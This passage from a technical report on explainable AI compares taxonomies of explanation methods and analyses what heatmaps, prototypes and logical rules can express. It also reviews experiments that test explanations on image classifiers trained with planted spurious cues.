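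Modality also predicts most of the ranking. All four visual methods stand to the left of both verbal ones, and the only combined method stands furthest right. From these seven methods, we cannot tell whether the expressiveness axis measures something separate or largely repeats the modality axis. A verbal method that states no relations would be a useful test. An Anchors rule such as "tumour visible and fat visible" is verbal but does not say where the two tissues lie relative to each other, and it's not obvious that it belongs to the right of the layer maps.

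In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) merged the terms of more than 50 surveys into one scheme. They treat expressiveness as the level of detail of the language an explanation uses, and list three rough measures that need no human judges: the average number of information units in an explanation, the number of relations it can express, and the kind of logic its rules belong to.

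The pT3 rule shows how these measures can conflict. It has four conditions, two of which are relations ("contains" and "touches"). A Grad-CAM map with 14 by 14 cells expresses no relations, so the rule is more expressive by that measure. But the map has 196 units if every cell counts as one, and perhaps two if only the red areas count, so it could have more or fewer units than the rule depending on how one counts.

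Comparing methods by their kind of logic doesn't work for heatmaps, and it doesn't separate LearnWithME from the contrastive rules, because both use rules about objects and their relations. Counting units would score far misses above near misses because far misses have longer explanations, even though near misses isolate the difference that matters.

### Where prototypes belong

The word "prototype" describes how someone chose what to show, whether the result is a picture or a sentence. A prototype can be a typical pT3 scan or a written description of a typical patient. Finzel recognises this and calls prototypes, near misses and scaffolding (moving step by step between general and detailed explanations) strategies. She says that she added no axis for them.

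The row for prototype-based explanation in her summary table contains only the temporal prototypes, although the dialogue system also shows typical tissue images. One method with prototypes is therefore placed among the heatmaps, and another is at the far right with rules. The box doesn't show whether a prototype would serve a student better than a highlight, because the dialogue system's position reflects everything it offers at once.

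The scheme by Schwalbe and Finzel avoids this problem by separating output type from presentation. Output type is what the explainee gets, such as an example, a prototype, a rule or the importance of features. Presentation is the form it takes, which can be pictures, text, sound or a combination. A prototype is therefore a distinct output type, whatever its modality.

Prototypes are harder to classify by scope. Schwalbe and Finzel do not mark ProtoPNet, the network that compares image patches with stored ones, as global. But they call feature visualisation, which produces or selects images that strongly activate some part of a network, both global and prototype-based. In a 2024 radiology trial, comparison with a prototype counted as a global explanation. In her conclusion, however, Finzel recommends prototypes for domains where a global view is not feasible, which suggests they are not global.

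These classifications differ partly because "scope" can refer to the picture or to its use. Suppose scan 212 is both the most typical pT3 scan in an archive and the one most similar to today's case. A program that shows the typical scan would show scan 212 to every patient's pathologist as information about the class, while one that shows the nearest match would select a new scan for the next patient. Today's pathologist sees the same image either way, so whoever classifies the method has to know how the program selected the scan, and then decide whether selection or use should count.

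ProtoDash, an algorithm in the IBM toolkit of Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), is hard to place by scope. It selects representative examples and gives each a weight. Their paper, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describes it as a way to summarise a data set or to explain a single case, and the software groups it with the tools for explaining data. Yet the paper classifies methods that explain decisions by similar examples as local.

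Sources also disagree about the scope of highlighting methods. Arya and colleagues classify SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, as local, as do Schwalbe and Finzel. Vilone and Longo (2021) list it as global in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*.

### Other ways to divide the field

Vilone and Longo reviewed more than 200 articles that introduced new methods. They added the format of the output (numerical, rules, textual, visual or mixed) to the usual dimensions, such as scope. This classification is finer than Finzel's modality axis in two ways. Finzel has no category for plain numbers, though many feature attributions are just numbers until a program displays them as colours. She also counts both a logical rule and its translation into a sentence as verbal, whereas in Vilone and Longo's scheme the pT3 rule in symbols and "Scan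 17 is pT3 because ..." could fall under different formats.

Vilone and Longo classify explanation methods by their output, whatever kind of model is being explained. A random forest, for example, consists of many decision trees and so of many rules. Feature Tweaking explains random forests by computing how far the input would have to shift to change class, so Vilone and Longo class it as a numerical explanation. They also report that developers find it useful when explanations accurately reflect a model's logic, which rules can express compactly, while lay people prefer a story about which features mattered most. They take this distinction from earlier literature and did not test it.

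Arya and colleagues start from the person who needs the explanation. Their taxonomy is a small decision tree that leads to a type of method through choices such as whether the explanation is fixed or interactive, about the data or the model, and local or global. They apply it to three people from an imaginary bank. A loan officer who wants to check an approval gets similar past applicants. A rejected applicant gets a contrastive explanation, which tells him what he could change. An executive who wants to know whether the model is sensible overall gets a readable surrogate model.

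The loan officer is a domain expert who wants to validate a decision, much like Finzel's pathologist. Finzel thinks highlighting may be enough for such an expert, while Arya and colleagues choose examples for the loan officer and also suggest showing a doctor similar known cases. Both choices are reasonable, but neither is based on a trial with the people concerned. The Bamberg dialogue would drop out at the first branch of the IBM tree, because the toolkit concentrates on explanations that don't respond to the user.

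In *Approaching Principles of XAI*, Ronge, Bauer and Rathgeber criticise earlier taxonomies, including Schwalbe and Finzel's, for leaving out an explanation's purpose and audience. Their own taxonomy arranges nine dimensions like a flowchart, starting with the goal and the target group (developer, deployer, user, regulator or the person affected), continuing through the technical choices and ending with the format. The dimension called "result modality" separates explanations that show which inputs mattered from those that show how the model computes. It does not distinguish pictures from words.

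Ronge and colleagues then traced four methods through the scheme and had trouble with the first two steps. LIME's inventors ran user studies, but Ronge and colleagues could only infer that the method was for deployers, developers or users. The inventors of a system that writes sentences about bird photographs said it was useful for non-experts but offered no user study to support that. When inventors don't establish who a method is for, anyone filling in an audience column is partly guessing.

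More recently, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* to replace fixed assignments, at least in principle, with a design process based on three questions: who needs an explanation, what needs explaining, and how to deliver it. They distinguish developers, operators (such as doctors), validators (such as auditors) and subjects (such as patients) by their goals and by how much they know about the field and about AI. They still match methods and formats to these groups, but call the method matches "indicative starting points".

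Even as starting points, the matches between formats and audiences are inconsistent. Their table of formats recommends visual explanations for developers, validators and operators, while the text describes them as especially powerful for operators and subjects. Interactive explanations suit operators and subjects according to the table, but developers, validators and skilled operators according to the text.

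The worked case is loose in the same way. In it, a clinician receives a warning that a heart patient may soon be back in hospital. Dhar and colleagues choose SHAP to explain the warning, although they had matched its family of methods to developers and validators. They acknowledge that a physician may not understand how SHAP works, and rely on a ranked bar chart and a one-sentence summary to solve this. This may well work. If it does, the right audience depends less on the method than on how its output is presented, and a taxonomy that assigns audiences to methods is based on the wrong factor.

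The schemes also differ in the audiences they list. Finzel includes novices who want to become experts, but the schemes by Dhar and colleagues and by Ronge and colleagues have no separate group for them. In those schemes, a medical student who reads pT3 rules to learn staging would have to count as a "user" or "operator", together with the pathologist from whom Finzel wants to distinguish her. Finzel's scheme, in turn, has no group for regulators.

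### Why the taxonomies disagree

Some of this disagreement comes from the way researchers build taxonomies. Speith (2022) examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* and found four approaches. Some papers sort methods by how they work, for instance by altering the input, and others by what they produce, such as feature importance, a surrogate or examples. A conceptual approach describes each method on several separate dimensions, and a mixed approach combines all these kinds of categories in one taxonomy.

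Speith is most critical of the mixed approach. Papers that use it often show "simplification", "feature relevance", "visual" and "local" as four neighbouring boxes, as if a method could belong to only one. LIME fits all four because it simplifies the model, rates features, can display the result as a picture and explains one decision.

Names cause confusion as well. "Explanation by simplification" usually means fitting a surrogate, but a newcomer might think it means simplifying the original model. In other cases, taxonomies disagree about how a method works. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are two attribution methods for neural networks. One taxonomy classifies DeepLIFT as altering the input and Integrated Gradients as using gradients. Another classifies Integrated Gradients as altering the input and DeepLIFT as exploiting the network's structure.

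Finzel's model belongs to the conceptual approach and avoids the worst of these faults, because "local" and "visual" are on different axes and a method can be both. Adding an axis for strategy would fit Speith's proposal, which combines the approaches by adding dimensions for how a method works and what it produces, and lets a method have several labels in one dimension. One of the reviewed papers has more than thirty dimensions, which is too many for an overview, so Speith also proposes a searchable database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them.

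Speith also suggests fidelity, which this report calls faithfulness, as a dimension. Finzel's box needs it for the free text that language models write. Such text is verbal, is usually about one decision, and can state any relation, absence or contrast that a sentence can. Its range of possible statements would put it at the far right, next to the dialogue system or beyond it. But the dialogue system takes its answers from a stored proof, while the language model may have made its answer up, and the box would not show this difference.

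### Placing ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet is not one of Finzel's seven methods, so it is a fair test of her axes. Suppose a hospital trains it to stage colon cancer from tissue scans, with ten prototypes for each of the four stages. For each new scan, it shows the patches that matched best, the stored patches they resemble, the similarity scores and the weights. Two careful readers now try to place ProtoPNet on the axes.

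The two readers start with modality. One calls the explanation visual, as Schwalbe and Finzel do, because it consists of pairs of pictures. The other would call it mixed, because the user can't tell which pair decided the case without the scores and weights. Both settle for visual because the only options are visual and verbal.

The two readers disagree about scope. The first sees an explanation of this scan, so she puts the method at the bottom. The second observes that the 40 stored patches and their weights are the same for every scan. Even on their own, they show what the network compares any scan with, so he extends the method over the full height, as Finzel does with the dialogue. Both descriptions are correct, because the first reader has placed one explanation and the second has placed the model it comes from.

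The two readers also disagree about expressiveness. Suppose the best match is a patch in which tumour borders on fat. The first reader considers ProtoPNet much more expressive than relevance propagation, since the user learns where the evidence is, what it resembles, and even that the two tissues touch. The second considers it only slightly more expressive than heatmaps, because he denies that the explanation conveys the contact. The patch shows it, but the network may have matched the colour or density of the cells. If the tumour and fat are in separate patches, the network ignores their relative position, because it takes the best match for each prototype from anywhere in the scan.

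Counting relations isn't enough to rank methods by expressiveness. "Looks like" is a relation between this scan and an old one, but the pathologist wants to know about the tissues within this scan. The count is therefore one or zero, depending on whether the reader includes resemblance between scans. Neither count shows whether resemblance should rank above or below the change over time in temporal prototypes.

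Written instructions could remove some of these differences, for example by telling raters to judge only what appears on the screen for one case, and one could then measure how often the raters agree. The instructions would not settle whom ProtoPNet is for. Its position near the heatmaps suggests experts, but its pictures help students in much the same way as the typical images in the dialogue system, which Finzel recommends to students.

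## What each form can and cannot state: logical and formal analysis

The two readers who tried to place ProtoPNet disagreed about whether a picture of tumour next to fat conveys that the contact mattered to the network. One way to settle such disputes is to ask which other models would have produced the same explanation. If a network that relies on the contact and one that relies on the colour of the cells both come with the same picture, the user can't tell from the picture which network she has. This test requires no user study, because it concerns the most that anyone could learn from an explanation.

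### Three gaps in highlighting

Rabold and colleagues argued in 2019 that highlights leave out feature values, absence and relations.

Their example of a feature value comes from facial expressions. A heatmap can show that the area around the eye counted towards recognising an emotion, but not whether it counted because the eye was wide open or the lid was tightened. On a tissue scan, red over the muscle layer could mean that the network responded to the cells' density, their shape or the stain.

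To illustrate absence, they imagine a system that classifies someone as not a terrorist because the person holds a flower and no weapon. A heatmap can colour the flower, but the missing weapon has no pixels. Finzel notes that an image has the same number of pixels whether or not they show the object of interest. Tumour staging also depends on absence, since a T2 tumour has grown into the muscle but not through it. A heatmap for pT2 can colour the tumour inside the muscle. It might also colour the clean fat beyond, but the fat would look just as red if the network used the presence of fat as a sign of pT2.

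Heatmaps can't express relations, as the pT3 example showed. If a heatmap marks a green block and a blue block, the user can't tell whether the network's decision depended on both blocks being present or on the green one being on top of the blue one. Rabold and colleagues also show two photographs with three windows marked in each. One building is a house because its windows are side by side, and the other is a tower because its windows are one above the other.

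Some heatmaps use blue for areas that counted against the label, but the blue may not show clearly that something is absent. Finzel considers this negative relevance ambiguous because its meaning depends on whether the label is correct and on what the competing classes look like. Suppose a scan labelled pT3 has blue over a band of muscle. If the label is right, the blue may mark tissue that pT3 and pT2 scans share but that the network associates more with pT2. If the label is wrong, the same blue may mark the evidence that should have determined the label. The pathologist would need to know the correct stage to interpret the colour, but she is using the heatmap to check the stage.

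Rabold and colleagues hold that rules from inductive logic programming can express all three kinds of information because they are first-order Horn clauses. This is right for values and relations, but expressing absence requires an addition. A strict Horn clause lists only conditions that hold, whereas a pT2 rule also needs a condition that does not hold. Logic programs usually add "not" and treat "not X" as true when they fail to prove X. "No tumour touches fat" then means only that the program found no such contact, perhaps because the software that marked the tissue missed a thin strip of fat.

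### Four functions behind one heatmap

A small calculation shows how much a heatmap can leave open. A model has two features, which are independent of each other and equally likely to be on or off. In the case at hand both are on, and the model's output is 1. At least four quite different functions fit this description:

| Function | Output, both on | Output, one on | Output, both off | Shapley value of each feature |
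|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "The two are the same" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| AND (both must be on) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| OR (one is enough) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |

The last column gives the division of credit that SHAP uses. Write v(S) for the model's average output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and the others vary at random. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the general formula. For the first of two features it reduces to

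φ₁ = ½ · (v({1}) − v(∅)) + ½ · (v({1, 2}) − v({2}))

The first bracket is what feature 1 adds on its own, and the second is what it adds to feature 2. For AND, v(∅) is 0.25 because one of the four combinations gives an output of 1. Fixing one feature at "on" raises the average output to 0.5, and fixing both raises it to 1. So φ₁ = ½ · 0.25 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.375.

Heatmap software often scales such values so that the largest gets the strongest colour. After scaling, all four functions produce the same heatmap, with two equally red patches. But the functions differ. If both features are off, "the two are the same" still gives 1, while the other three give 0. If only one is on, AND gives 0 and OR gives 1.

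Printing the numbers next to the colours separates AND and OR from each other and from the rest, but the average and "the two are the same" both give each feature 0.25. Functions that output only yes or no can also produce identical numbers. With three features, all on, "at least two are on" and "an odd number are on" both give every feature a value of 1/6, although they disagree whenever one or two features are on.

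Other attribution methods give the same weights to a different set of functions. If LIME fits its weighted sum (without a constant term) to all four combinations of the two inputs and counts them equally, each input gets a weight of 1/3 for both AND and "the two are the same", 1/2 for the average, and 2/3 for OR.

A single prototype leaves the same ambiguity as the scaled heatmap. The case with both features on is a natural prototype for all four functions, since each gives its highest output there. Adding a near miss with one feature on would separate OR from AND, but AND and "the two are the same" both output no for it. The user would need a third example, with both features off, to tell those two apart. Examples of every combination would identify any function, but 20 on/off features already have more than a million combinations.

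A rule can remove the doubt in one sentence, such as "the output is 1 if and only if both features are on". The words "and only if" are essential, because "if both features are on, the output is 1" is true of all four functions. The pT3 rule also has this weaker form. A logic program treats its rules as complete, so it does not assign pT3 to a scan that no pT3 rule covers. But a pathologist who sees just one of those rules learns what is enough for pT3 and nothing about the scans that the rule doesn't cover.

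### The same problem in realistic models

We can learn little about neural networks from toy functions, but there are also general results. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines attribution methods with two properties that many researchers consider desirable. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over a baseline set of comparison inputs. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its effect were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

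The central theorem concerns how the output changes when one feature moves a little. For any behaviour near the case, such as an output that rises with the feature, and any number, there is a model that behaves this way near the case and for which the feature's attribution is exactly that number. This is possible because the attribution also depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the case. Changing the model there changes the attribution without affecting the behaviour near the case.

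A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence as a limit on any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two such behaviours:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the test correctly recognises each of the two behaviours, each for the least favourable model. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit. So a positive attribution does not in general mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and an attribution of zero does not mean that the feature has no effect.

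The theorem assumes that features can take a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few values, and that the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition. The on/off example illustrates the theorem but does not meet its assumptions.

Bilodeau and colleagues also examined models other than the least favourable one, which the theorem covers. For a family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard data sets and tested whether attribution methods could identify which direction to move a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every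 method was close to guessing.

Each feature in the image result was a single pixel, which limits how far the result applies to heatmaps. A pathologist asks about patches of tissue, and a method that is unreliable for one pixel may be more reliable for a whole patch. For a well-defined question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and recording the model's output.

Günther and colleagues analyze rules as well as attributions. They start with all the models that a user considers possible. The prediction narrows these down to the models that give this output for this case, and the explanation may narrow them down further. They call an explanation *informative* if it can also rule out some previously possible pattern of predictions on other cases. Otherwise, the user learns nothing certain from it about how the model treats those cases.

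For decision trees of unlimited depth, any finite number of SHAP values is uninformative in this sense. SHAP values become informative if the user knows that the tree has at most a certain depth. Similarly, in the on/off example, a user who already knows that the function is either AND or OR can tell from a Shapley value of 0.375 that it is AND.

Rules can have the same problem. If an anchor has a precision below 100%, some cases covered by the rule get a different label. Such an anchor is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because the tree can place the exceptions anywhere among the covered cases, so the user can't be certain about the label of any particular case. Only a rule without exceptions guarantees the label for a whole region, and in practice the Anchors method tolerates some exceptions.

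This is a demanding standard, since a rule that holds for 99% of the cases it covers is useful to most people. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from high probability to future work. Their proofs also cover only tabular data, so they don't directly apply to tissue scans. Still, the proofs are a reason not to assume that an explanation is more informative merely because it is a rule.

### Why "touches" needs variables

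Many rules that explain classifiers are propositional, meaning they combine fixed yes/no statements about a case, such as "tumour present" and "fat present". In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) consider such rules, including those from Anchors, not expressive enough for many problems.

A developer could add "tumour touches fat" to the list of statements, but that covers only this one relation, and only if the developer thought of it beforehand. Otherwise, the rule has to refer to individual patches. If the software divides a scan into 50 patches, a propositional version of the pT3 rule would have to cover all 2,450 ordered pairs: patch 1 is tumour and touches patch 2, which is fat, or patch 1 is tumour and touches patch 3, which is fat, and so on. A scan with 51 patches would need a new rule.

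The original pT3 rule is first-order, which means that it has variables, here B and C, that can stand for any patch. Because B appears in both tumour(B) and touches(B, C), the patch that touches fat must be the same patch that is tumour. Without this link, a scan with tumour deep inside the muscle and healthy tissue against the fat would also satisfy the rule, since it contains tumour, fat and something that touches the fat.

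*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) presents a rule language in which a condition can compare two features with each other. In such a language, the rule that two on/off features are the same can be written as x₁ = x₂, while a language that can only compare a feature with a fixed value has to list both possibilities, both on or both off. This is a small step towards expressing relations, but the features still form a fixed list.

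### Languages for questioning a model

Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, designed a logical language called FOIL so that users could ask their own questions about a model instead of accepting one ready-made explanation. FOIL deals with models whose features and outputs are all yes or no. It has two basic terms. One states that the model's output is yes for a fully described case. The other states that one description is part of another, as "married, no children" is part of the full description of a loan applicant. With these two terms and ordinary logic, a bank can ask whether its model would ever give a loan to someone who is married and has no children.

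FOIL can also define a *sufficient reason*, a part of the case that fixes the model's answer whatever the remaining features are, and a *minimal* sufficient reason, which contains nothing superfluous. When both features are on, the only minimal sufficient reason under AND is the two features together, while under OR each feature alone is one. The function "the two are the same" has the same minimal sufficient reason as AND in this case, so even an exact reason of this kind doesn't distinguish those two functions.

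The variables in FOIL stand for whole or partial descriptions of cases, not for pieces of tissue. FOIL is therefore a first-order language for asking about propositional models. It can't express that one piece of tissue touches another unless contact is already a feature.

Some FOIL questions are hard to answer even for decision trees, which many people consider readable. One is whether a partial description can be completed so that the model outputs yes and would still do so if any single feature were changed. Arenas and colleagues prove that this question is NP-hard, so no known algorithm answers it quickly for every tree. On trees with up to 350 features and 1,000 leaves, though, their program answered random queries in 0.2 seconds on average and never took more than 2.5 seconds.

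*ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) shows that FOIL also can't express some simple ideas. Consider a decision tree that answers yes if its first three features are all on or its last four are all on. In a case with all seven on, each group is a minimal sufficient reason, because every feature in it is needed. Only the group of three is a *minimum* one, meaning that no sufficient reason has fewer features. The paper proves that no single FOIL formula can pick out the minimum for every decision tree. Each formula has a size limit beyond which it can't tell a group of n features from a group of n + 1.

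The new language, ExplAIner, adds a term for comparing how many features two descriptions specify. Users can then query the largest number of features that can change in a case without changing the answer. This query separates AND from "the two are the same". Under AND no other case gets a yes, whereas under "the two are the same" both features can change at once without changing the answer. ExplAIner also restricts how users may combine its terms, so that a fixed number of calls to a standard logic solver can answer any given query. That guarantee covers decision trees and certain logical circuits, but not neural networks in general.

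Verbal rules can state relations that highlights can't, but logical languages don't cover everything that highlights can express. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of counts over all subsets of the features, and according to the 2021 paper, FOIL would need new machinery for counting and for running through subsets to express it. Similarly, the pT3 rule doesn't show the pathologist which of its conditions raised the score most. An attribution does convey this kind of information, within the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues describe.

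### When there is no word for the reason

Someone has to choose the vocabulary for a rule. In their demonstration with coloured blocks, Rabold and colleagues gave their system three colours and six spatial relations, such as "left of" and "on". The system could learn any suitable combination of these terms. If the network being explained had relied on the texture of the blocks, the system could have produced only a rule about colour or position that happened to give similar answers.

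The vocabulary also affects how long a rule has to be. "An odd number of features are on" is short only because the word "odd" is available. With 20 features and only "and", "or" and "not", a plain list of the combinations that satisfy the rule would have 524,288 entries. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows more generally that for a function that behaves randomly, any explanation much simpler than the function must contain substantial errors. Simple functions do have simple, exact explanations. No one knows in advance which kind a tissue classifier resembles, but a short rule that matches it well is evidence that it is simple, at least on the scans tested so far.

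Names for relations can also mislead. Finzel and colleagues discuss a classifier that distinguishes teapots from vases, and a rule that something is a teapot because its spout is to the right of its handle. This is true only of teapots facing right. "Left of" would mean even less on a tissue slide, which a technician can mount either way round, but "touches" stays true when the slide is turned.

Prototypes have an advantage when the reason is a texture or a gestalt, an overall look that people recognise without listing its parts, because a typical image can show that look without naming it. Finzel gives skin disease, where it is difficult to generalise, as an example of a field that suits prototypes. The study by Wulczyn and colleagues offers some support, since annotators learned to identify the tumour-beside-fat pattern even though it was not on the pathologists' standard list.

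But pathologists could put that pattern into words once they had seen it, so the lack of a word may be a temporary problem. Some textures already had names, and NetDissect, an early method for finding concepts inside image networks, included textures in its list of concepts. Finzel and colleagues object that such fixed lists restrict explanations to what the designers already had in mind. A rule writer has to choose a reason, which may be wrong, while a prototype leaves the user to find the reason.

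### How much better highlights can close the gaps

The criticism of highlights mostly concerns a single map that answers "why this class?". Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that users have other questions too, and that a map should be made for the one they are asking. They sort questions by *reference frame*, which is either pointwise ("Why a husky?") or contrastive ("Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"), and by *granularity*, which is either a single class or a group of classes ("Why a dog?"). For the colon scan, a pathologist could ask "Why pT3?", "Why pT3 and not pT2?" or "Why a late stage and not an early one?", and each question might need a different map.

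Elisha and colleagues score a contrastive map by blacking out the pixels it ranks highest, from 10% of the image up to 90%, and measuring how far the classifier shifts from the predicted class to the alternative. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network, Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) scored 25.07, compared with 22.64 for an adapted Grad-CAM and 15.91 for an adapted SHAP. IIA came third among the methods for this type of network on an older contrastive score, which the researchers interpret as a weakness of that score. They may be right, but several of them invented IIA, so a test by another group would be more convincing.

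A contrastive map removes part of the ambiguity that Finzel describes, because the user knows which competing class the colours refer to. It doesn't add relations. In the on/off example, the contrast is the output for yes minus the output for no. Its Shapley values are twice the original ones, so the average and "the two are the same" still have the same values, now 0.5.

Concept-level relevance goes further towards showing feature values. Finzel and colleagues describe a method called concept relevance propagation (CRP), which extends layer-wise relevance propagation. An ordinary LRP heatmap mixes the contributions of many filters, the parts of a convolutional layer that each respond to some learned pattern. CRP makes a separate heatmap for one filter c by setting the relevance of the others to zero on the way back to the pixels:

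Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · δ(j, c) · Rⱼ

This is the basic LRP rule with one new factor, δ(j, c), which is 1 for the chosen filter and 0 for all others. Suppose three filters have relevance of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3. CRP can make three maps that start from these amounts and add up to the ordinary heatmap. For each filter, it also finds the images in which that filter contributed most. A pathologist who looks at these images may be able to name the pattern, for example "densely packed nuclei", and so learn what in the red area mattered.

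The method assumes that each filter stands for one concept. In trained networks this is often not the case, which is why ProDG rotates the channels before it looks for prototypes. CRP could reveal a relation if a filter responded to the border between tumour and fat. But if "tumour" and "fat" have separate filters, the user gets two maps and still doesn't know whether the contact between tumour and fat mattered. Finzel and colleagues use CRP to find the concepts and then learn relational rules about them with inductive logic programming.

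Another possible repair is to score pairs of features. The score for a pair can be the sum of the outputs with both features on and both off, minus the two outputs with only one on. This gives 0 for the average, 2 for "the two are the same", 1 for AND and −1 for OR, so it distinguishes all four functions. But a pair has no single location on the image, and a Grad-CAM map with 14 by 14 cells has 19,110 pairs. If it showed them all, the heatmap would lose its main advantage, that a pathologist can read it at a glance.

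### What the explanation contains and what the reader adds

These results concern the content of an explanation, and a reader may take away more or less than that. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) describes explainability as a process in which people reason about what they can see of a model and interpret it with their background knowledge. Two people with different knowledge can therefore understand the same explanation differently.

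When a heatmap shows red on both sides of the border between tumour and fat, a pathologist may well conclude that the network detected the contact, because she would look for contact herself. She might be right, but her conclusion rests on her knowledge of pathology, not on the heatmap. Günther and colleagues add that better presentation cannot supply information that an explanation lacks.

Readers can also miss or misunderstand what a rule does state. The propositional pT3 rule with 2,450 alternatives is exact, but hardly anyone would read it to the end. A student who reads the short version, "if tumour touches fat, the scan is pT3", may take "if" to mean "only if" and rule out pT3 whenever she sees no contact. Experiments would be needed to measure how often readers infer too much.

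## Tests on models whose reasons are known

Researchers cannot check an ordinary tissue classifier's heatmap against the classifier's true reason, because they don't know that reason. They therefore build classifiers whose reasons they know. They prepare training images in which some cue predicts the label, train a network on them, confirm that the network relies on the cue, and test whether an explanation reveals it.

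Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, put a number on the confirmation step. They take images that lack the cue and that the network does not assign to class j, add the cue, and count how often the label changes to j:

cue score = P(label with the cue = j | label without the cue ≠ j)

They treat a network as relying on a cue if the score is above 0.85, and as sound if the score is below 0.1 for every cue and class. In the colon example, the cue could be a dark stain. If a program darkened a set of pT2 scans and the network then labelled nine in ten of them pT3, the network would count as relying on the stain.

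### Swapping blocks to find a relation

Rabold and colleagues tested LIME-Aleph, their system for turning a network's reason into a rule, on artificial pictures of coloured blocks. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red background and blocks in the cells of an 8 by 8 grid. A picture belongs to the class if a green block is to the left of a blue one. A small convolutional network trained to recognise the class reached 93.47% accuracy on the validation pictures.

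To explain one picture, LIME-Aleph first uses LIME to pick the most important cells. Rabold and colleagues asked for three, which gave them the two blocks and a piece of background. The program then records each cell's colour and the spatial relations between the cells. For each relation, it swaps the two cells in the picture and runs the network on the result. Ordinary LIME would hide a block, whereas a swap changes only the blocks' positions. The altered picture becomes a positive example for Aleph if the network still gives the class a probability of at least 0.8, and a negative example otherwise.

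The network gave the first picture a probability of 89.83%. Aleph learned from the original and its altered copies, seven examples in all, three positive and four negative. It found a single rule that fitted all seven: the picture belongs to the class if it contains a green block to the left of a blue block. For another picture it learned a rule with a different structure but the same meaning.

The rule is the one Rabold and colleagues used to label the pictures, and a plain heatmap of the two blocks could not have conveyed it. It may not be exactly the network's rule, however. The network got about one validation picture in fifteen wrong, so its own rule must differ somewhat from the intended one, and seven versions of one picture are probably too few to show where the two differ.

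A second experiment used towers of three blocks, with blue at the bottom and green and cyan above it in either order. The network learned this even better, with 98.70% accuracy, but the explanations were worse. With three cells selected, Aleph's rule was only that the cyan block stands on something, and it fitted 9 of the 11 examples. With four cells, the rule was that cyan is above blue. Every tower satisfies both rules, but so does a stack with green at the bottom, blue in the middle and cyan on top, which isn't a tower. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are too general.

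The method also depends on blocks of equal size, a list of relations written by the researchers, and cells that can be swapped without leaving a trace. Rabold and colleagues name the irregular outlines of objects in photographs as an obstacle. If a program swapped a patch of tumour with a patch of fat, the scan would have cut edges that no real tissue has, and the network might react to those.

### A colour that the heatmaps did not show

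*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) uses a planted cue that covers the same pixels as the legitimate evidence. Its data set, CLEVR-Hans, consists of computer-rendered scenes of simple objects. Every scene in one class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training and validation scenes, but its colour is random in the test scenes.

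On the three-class version, a standard convolutional network correctly classified 99.55% of the validation scenes but only 70.34% of the test scenes. The difference shows that it had relied on planted cues, mainly the colour grey. Its Grad-CAM maps were too diffuse to show which objects mattered, let alone which of their properties.

Stammer and colleagues then tried to correct the network by training it with an extra penalty for heatmaps that highlighted areas outside the relevant objects. Afterwards the maps clearly marked the right objects, but accuracy on the test scenes rose only to 70.77%. A developer who judged the network by its heatmaps would have wrongly concluded that the correction had worked.

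The comparison model first converts the scene into a table with a row for each object and columns for its size, shape, material, colour and position, then classifies the table. The explanation scores each table entry, so "grey" gets a separate score from "cube". This model also learned the planted cues, and its accuracy fell from 98.55% on the validation scenes to 81.71% on the test scenes, but this time the explanation showed that it was using the cues. Simulated feedback that gave the model the correct reasons raised its test accuracy to 91.31%. A single instruction never to use the colour grey raised accuracy on the cube-and-cylinder class from about 53% to 83%, although these figures vary by eight to ten points between training runs.

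This is good evidence that heatmaps can hide a cue, but weaker evidence for rules. The two explanations are of different models, so the experiment doesn't compare two ways of explaining one network. The more informative explanation is itself a feature attribution, because Stammer and colleagues computed the scores in the table with Integrated Gradients. It exposed the grey cube without needing a logical rule because it had a separate entry for colour, which the first part of the model had learned to recognise from labelled examples.

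### Cues that no one suspects

Stammer and colleagues knew about the grey cube before they looked at any explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues ask what happens when the user lacks such knowledge. In their example, an engineer receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, unaware that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image.

Researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three cues in one class: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They tested four highlighting methods, a concept method called TCAV, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a decision. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images.

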